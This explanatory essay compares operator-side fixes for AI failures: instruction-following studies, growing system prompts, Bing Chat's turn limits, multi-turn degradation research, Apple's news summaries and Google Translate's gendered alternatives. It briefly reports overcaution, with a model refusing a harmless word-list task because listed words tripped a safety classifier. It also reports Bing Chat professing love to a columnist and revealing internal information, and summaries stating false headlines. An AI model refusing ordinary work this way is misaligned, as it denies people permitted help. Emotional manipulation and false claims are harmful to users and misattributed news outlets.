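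Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that the leading models of May 2026 included all 500 words in that test. With longer lists, GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused the task, apparently because words on the list such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" triggered a safety classifier. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, but it released its data and code.

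Including a word is an unusually easy instruction. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, mixed required and forbidden words with rules about length, paragraphs, and the opening and closing text. The table gives the share of answers that broke no rule at all:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
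| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

These figures look much worse than Arize's partly because one broken rule spoils an answer. If a model follows each of *n* rules with probability *r*, and its failures are independent, then

*share of perfect answers* = *r*ⁿ

A model that follows each rule 99% of the time would follow all 40 rules in 67% of its answers (0.99⁴⁰) and all 80 in 45%.

Having more rules to break explains only part of the decline. Sonnet 5 evidently also became less reliable on each rule as more were added, even though most of the added rules were of the easier kind. If it had followed each rule as reliably at 40 rules as at ten, about 78% of its answers (0.94⁴) would have been perfect, instead of 24%. At 80 rules, laying them out as a list, a table or prose made no difference to the result.

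Models can follow even fewer rules at once when the rules are harder. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on combinations of up to 12 demanding rules, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven rules it satisfied all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Letting a model correct its own answer or make five attempts helped it follow only one or two more rules.

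In Vasileva's tests, compliance fell most for rules that a model had to keep track of throughout an answer and hardly fell for simple yes-or-no choices. In a long prompt, a model may therefore follow a ban on the word "goblin" more reliably than a request to avoid flattery, which takes judgement in every sentence.

Instructions can also contradict each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 instructions at random. Models followed about 96% of instructions when given one at a time, but when given 20 together, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because no answer can have both at most 50 words and at least 150. But about 12% of the pairs that a model could have satisfied together also failed much more often than expected. Rewriting the list to group related rules and settle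 conflicts raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed by 11 percentage points but did not help Sonnet.

Models also follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. Kutomanov describes a test with 50-turn dialogues in which compliance with a single instruction fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. With several instructions at once, it fell by more than 38%.

None of these tests includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, which may do better.

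### A prompt that grows by one line per incident

An operator who starts with ten rules and adds one after each weekly incident will have 40 after 30 weeks. In Eliav's test, Sonnet 5 gave perfect answers 94% of the time with ten rules and 24% with 40. The drop would probably be smaller in a real product, because Eliav's rules applied to every answer, while most rules added after incidents matter only occasionally. But nothing signals when the model drops an instruction, so the thirtieth added rule could make the model less likely to follow the first without anyone noticing.

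Operators could delete old lines to make room, but they seldom do. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced the history of instruction files for AI programming tools in 1,867 software projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it individually. About two-thirds of deleted instructions disappeared in wholesale rewrites, after which the files grew faster than before.

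Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why instructions were added, which also keeps old filters in place around other models. Only 0.9% of the instructions had a recorded reason. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts without owners or tests and for phrases whose purpose nobody remembers.

Recording the reason for each line seems to help keep prompts short. Chakrabarti ran an experiment in which language models maintained prompts over 51 rounds of feedback. Without comments, the prompts ended up about three times as long as a reference version. With comments recording why each line was there and whether it had worked, they were only 1.4% longer than the reference. Both sets of prompts met 44% of the requirements. The model doing the task never saw the comments, so they didn't give it more to read. The files came from programming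 projects and the experiment used artificial tasks, so the benefit for a chatbot's system prompt is less certain. Chakrabarti also advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety instructions from automatic pruning.

An operator can test whether an old system prompt line is still needed by running the model without it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with the goblin instructions removed. A later model, trained on the filtered data, may not need those instructions. OpenAI could check by running that model on the same tasks with and without them and counting how often it mentions goblins.

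## Bing Chat and Apple's news summaries: changing how people use a system

Operators can also change what people can do with a product, or what they see on the screen, without changing the model or its instructions. Microsoft did this in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In a two-hour conversation, Bing Chat told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Researchers and other journalists got it to become "emotional", reveal internal information or lose track of the conversation, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023).

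### A limit of five turns

On 17 February Microsoft limited each chat session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. A turn is one question from the user and one reply from Bing. Microsoft set the limits because "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model", according to its *The new Bing & Edge*. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic. Clicking a broom icon cleared the context, the earlier conversation that the model reads before each reply.

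The company added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A turn contains two messages, so the 1% figure covers only conversations of 25 turns or more. It leaves out those of six to 24 turns, which the cap also cut short.

A cap has false positives, just as a classifier gate does. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 sessions would have gone past five turns, and two of those would have gone wrong. The cap prevents the two bad conversations but also interrupts 98 good ones. However, it works without analyzing what users write, so Microsoft could introduce it within days, and users can't get around it by rewording their messages.

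Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, posted the following week, explained that internal testing would not typically produce such long sessions. Users had also asked for longer chats. Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The limits reached 20 and 200 on 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), and 30 and 300 on 1 June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*.

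Microsoft was also working on the fault. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* describes a new tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's words from search results and its own earlier replies. The cap seems to have given the engineers time for this work. They raised it in small steps so they could stop if the old behaviour came back.

### Why long conversations go wrong

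The best-known study of the problem, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), took 600 tasks that a user would normally give in one message and split each into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the melting rate comes last. A model that answers too early divides 60 by 20, gets three hours, and may keep that answer after receiving the melting rate.

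Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the task was split across several messages. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when the same pieces were listed in a single message, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to measure how much the results varied. The models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. They answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on their own earlier answers.

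These losses appeared in conversations of only two turns, so a cap of five would not have prevented them. The study also measured wrong answers and not the hostile or lovesick replies that embarrassed Microsoft. It does support clearing the context, though. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored as follows:

| How GPT-4o received the task | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list, in a new conversation | 90.9 |
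| One piece per turn, then a final message repeating them all | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |

Repeating everything at the end of the old conversation helped, but it left the model's earlier mistakes in the context. Starting a new conversation removes those mistakes, though the user then has to put all the details in the first message. Bing's broom icon started a new conversation without carrying those details over.

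Newer models still have the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of these tasks and tried them on eight models, whose average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4% when the task arrived over several turns. That average includes some small, old models, but two recent ones also lost a lot:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several turns | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several turns |
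|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 97% | 88% | 96% | 93% |
| Arithmetic | 95% | 65% | 95% | 77% |
| Calling software tools | 95% | 51% | 87% | 41% |
| Database queries | 94% | 42% | 94% | 43% |

Programming has clearly improved, perhaps because developers train their models heavily on long coding sessions.

Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user suggest a change and then reject it. This should not have affected the answer, but it lowered average accuracy by another eight points. About 60% of the new errors contained the rejected suggestion. When the user suggested and rejected four changes in a row, accuracy fell by about 21 points on four of the models, compared with eight points for four rounds of harmless clarification.

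Other tests find smaller losses. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models with users who added details, revised them and switched tasks. After six such changes, GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on arithmetic, but only from 86% to 80% on repairing software. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) reports that systems that look up documents lost an average of 16.3% when they searched with only the user's latest message, and 11.7% when they searched with all the user's messages so far. An operator can switch to searching with all the messages without changing the model.

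The closest recent evidence to Bing's trouble comes from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks replies for faults of conduct such as a flattering tone or speaking as if the model were human. Grok 4.7 did best of 16 models but still failed at least one check in 39% of whole conversations, compared with 32% of opening messages. Some of that rise would occur even if the model's behaviour never got worse, because a conversation with several replies gives it more chances to fail a check.

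### False headlines under the BBC's name

A cap on turns would not have helped Apple, because its faulty feature wrote only a single line of text. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, combines several notifications from one app into a short summary. In December 2024, within days of its UK launch, it showed some iPhone users a summary of BBC News notifications that included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple and noted that the same summary had described two other stories correctly.

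A month earlier, a summary of New York Times alerts had included "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false summaries, both shown under the BBC's logo. One stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which he had not yet played, and the other that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

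Apple first offered a clearer label. Until then, as heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* explains, only a small icon had marked the summaries, so readers could easily mistake Apple's words for the BBC's. Press groups called the label inadequate. In mid-January 2025, after another error involving The Washington Post, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in the test version of its next update, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple also put the remaining summaries in italics. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that people who turned on the feature now saw a warning about possible errors.

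Summaries are easy to switch off by category because the phone can check which app sent a notification without interpreting the text. For the same reason, the switch removes correct summaries as well as false ones, and it doesn't cover a news story that arrives by email or in a group chat.

News summaries came back in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26, with several additions:

| Addition | What the user sees |
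|---|---|
| Choice during setup | Separate settings for news and entertainment, and for other categories of app |
| Warning during setup | Red text saying that summaries may change a headline's meaning, with advice to verify |
| Permanent label | Italics and the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" |
| One-time question | "Turn Off" or "Continue", under a summary from a news app |
| Feedback | A way to report a bad summary |

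The detail about the red text comes from 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Accounts differ on how much choice users had, which matters because many people never change a default. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) describes users opting in or out by category, while iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* says the news summaries turn on automatically with Apple Intelligence.

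Early testers found the errors only partly fixed, according to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*. The feature reached the public that autumn. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, published about a month later, says its writer had seen no reports of problems. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the labels worked. Apple had also been improving the models behind the summaries, as 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* points out, and some users had presumably turned the summaries off. The models have changed again since then, and many features of iOS 27 use a newer generation of Apple Intelligence (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27*).

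### Two translations instead of one

Google Translate had a harder problem than Apple, because its input sometimes lacked the information it needed, while Apple's model had been given the correct headline. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Google Translate used to choose one, usually the stereotypical one. Gmail could drop gendered pronouns from its suggestions, but an English translation of this sentence needs a subject.

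In December 2018 Google began to show both versions. Melvin Johnson, one of its engineers, described the steps in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (2018):

1. A classifier decides whether the Turkish sentence leaves the person's gender open.
2. If it does, the software asks the translation model for a feminine version, a masculine version and an ordinary one.
3. A final check shows the pair only if each version has the requested gender and they differ in nothing else. Otherwise the user gets the ordinary translation.

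The last step prevented unfair pairs, such as "she is a doctor" beside "he is a great doctor". It was so strict that users saw both versions for only about 60% of the sentences that needed them.

The 2018 system involved retraining, because the translation model had to learn to respond to a request for a gender. In Google's 2020 replacement, the translation model produces its usual sentence, and a separate, smaller model rewrites "he" as "she" or the reverse. Johnson reported that, for Turkish, this avoided 95% of the unjustified choices of gender, up from 60%.

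Apple's summaries have the same gap in their input. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's model on 70,000 short texts in which a pronoun could refer to people in different professions. In 77% of the summaries, the model linked the pronoun to one person anyway, and 67% of those choices, or about half of all the summaries, followed gender stereotypes. A notification has little room for both readings, but it could keep the original's ambiguity.

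### Choosing between the tools

| Tool | What still goes wrong | What correct uses lose | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | Failures within the limit | Long conversations that were going well | Start again and repeat the details |
| Switching off one kind of content | Failures in other content | Every correct summary of that kind | Read the originals |
| Label or warning | Everything, since the output is unchanged | Some trust in correct output | Notice it, then check |
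| Offering alternatives | Cases the software fails to recognise as ambiguous | A little space on the screen | Choose |

Offering alternatives has the smallest downside but works only when the possible answers are few and the software can produce them all. Printing a true version beside the false Mangione headline would not have fixed it, because software that could identify the true version would not need to print both. A usage limit suits a failure that depends on how people use the product, as Bing's did. When a single output can do serious harm and the operator can identify the risky content in advance, switching off output for that content is the safest of the four options.

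### Whether warnings work

A warning that appears on every summary doesn't help the reader find the false ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 summaries are wrong, and the warning makes a reader disbelieve one in five at random. The reader then rejects 2 false summaries and 18 true ones.

Experiments suggest that something like this happens. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions, see a language model's advice, and answer again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some left out the explicit answer. These changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at judging when to follow advice.

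A label that only names the source may do even less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written policy arguments for their study *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the arguments changed people's views about as much with an AI label as with a human-expert label or no label. Persuasion differs from trust in a news alert, because readers can judge an argument on its merits but rely on the source to judge whether a headline is true.

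Giving people sources to check looks more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, while explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. An iPhone user can check a summary by opening it to see the original notifications, but someone who glances at a locked phone has no reason to open it.

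Nobody appears to have published a test of Apple's own italics or red text. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* expresses doubt that people would understand why some notifications were in italics, which an experiment could easily settle.

### Who has to catch the mistake

Critics object that such changes make users do the operator's job. Apple warns people to verify its summaries, but anyone who reads every original gains nothing from a summary. Willison (2024) went further, arguing that it is irresponsible to leave headlines to a language model without human review.

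The defence is that users sometimes know things the model cannot. Someone translating a sentence about their own doctor knows whether the doctor is a woman, so they are the right person to choose between two translations. But the reader of a false headline has no such knowledge. The objection also applies less well to caps and switched-off features, which inconvenience users but don't require them to spot errors.

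A user's consent also doesn't protect the BBC, which never agreed to have Apple rewrite its headlines and whose reputation suffers when a summary is false. The permanent label helps the BBC by identifying Apple as the author, even if readers believe the summaries as readily as before. Reporters Without Borders wanted more, and said the feature should not return until there was "zero risk" of a false headline, a standard that no summariser or human editor could meet.

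Apple could take some of the burden off users by measuring the errors itself. It could compare a sample of summaries with the original headlines, publish the error rate, and switch off summaries in any category where the rate exceeded a set limit. Apple already asks users to report bad summaries, but when the BBC first complained, it had not said how many reports it had received.
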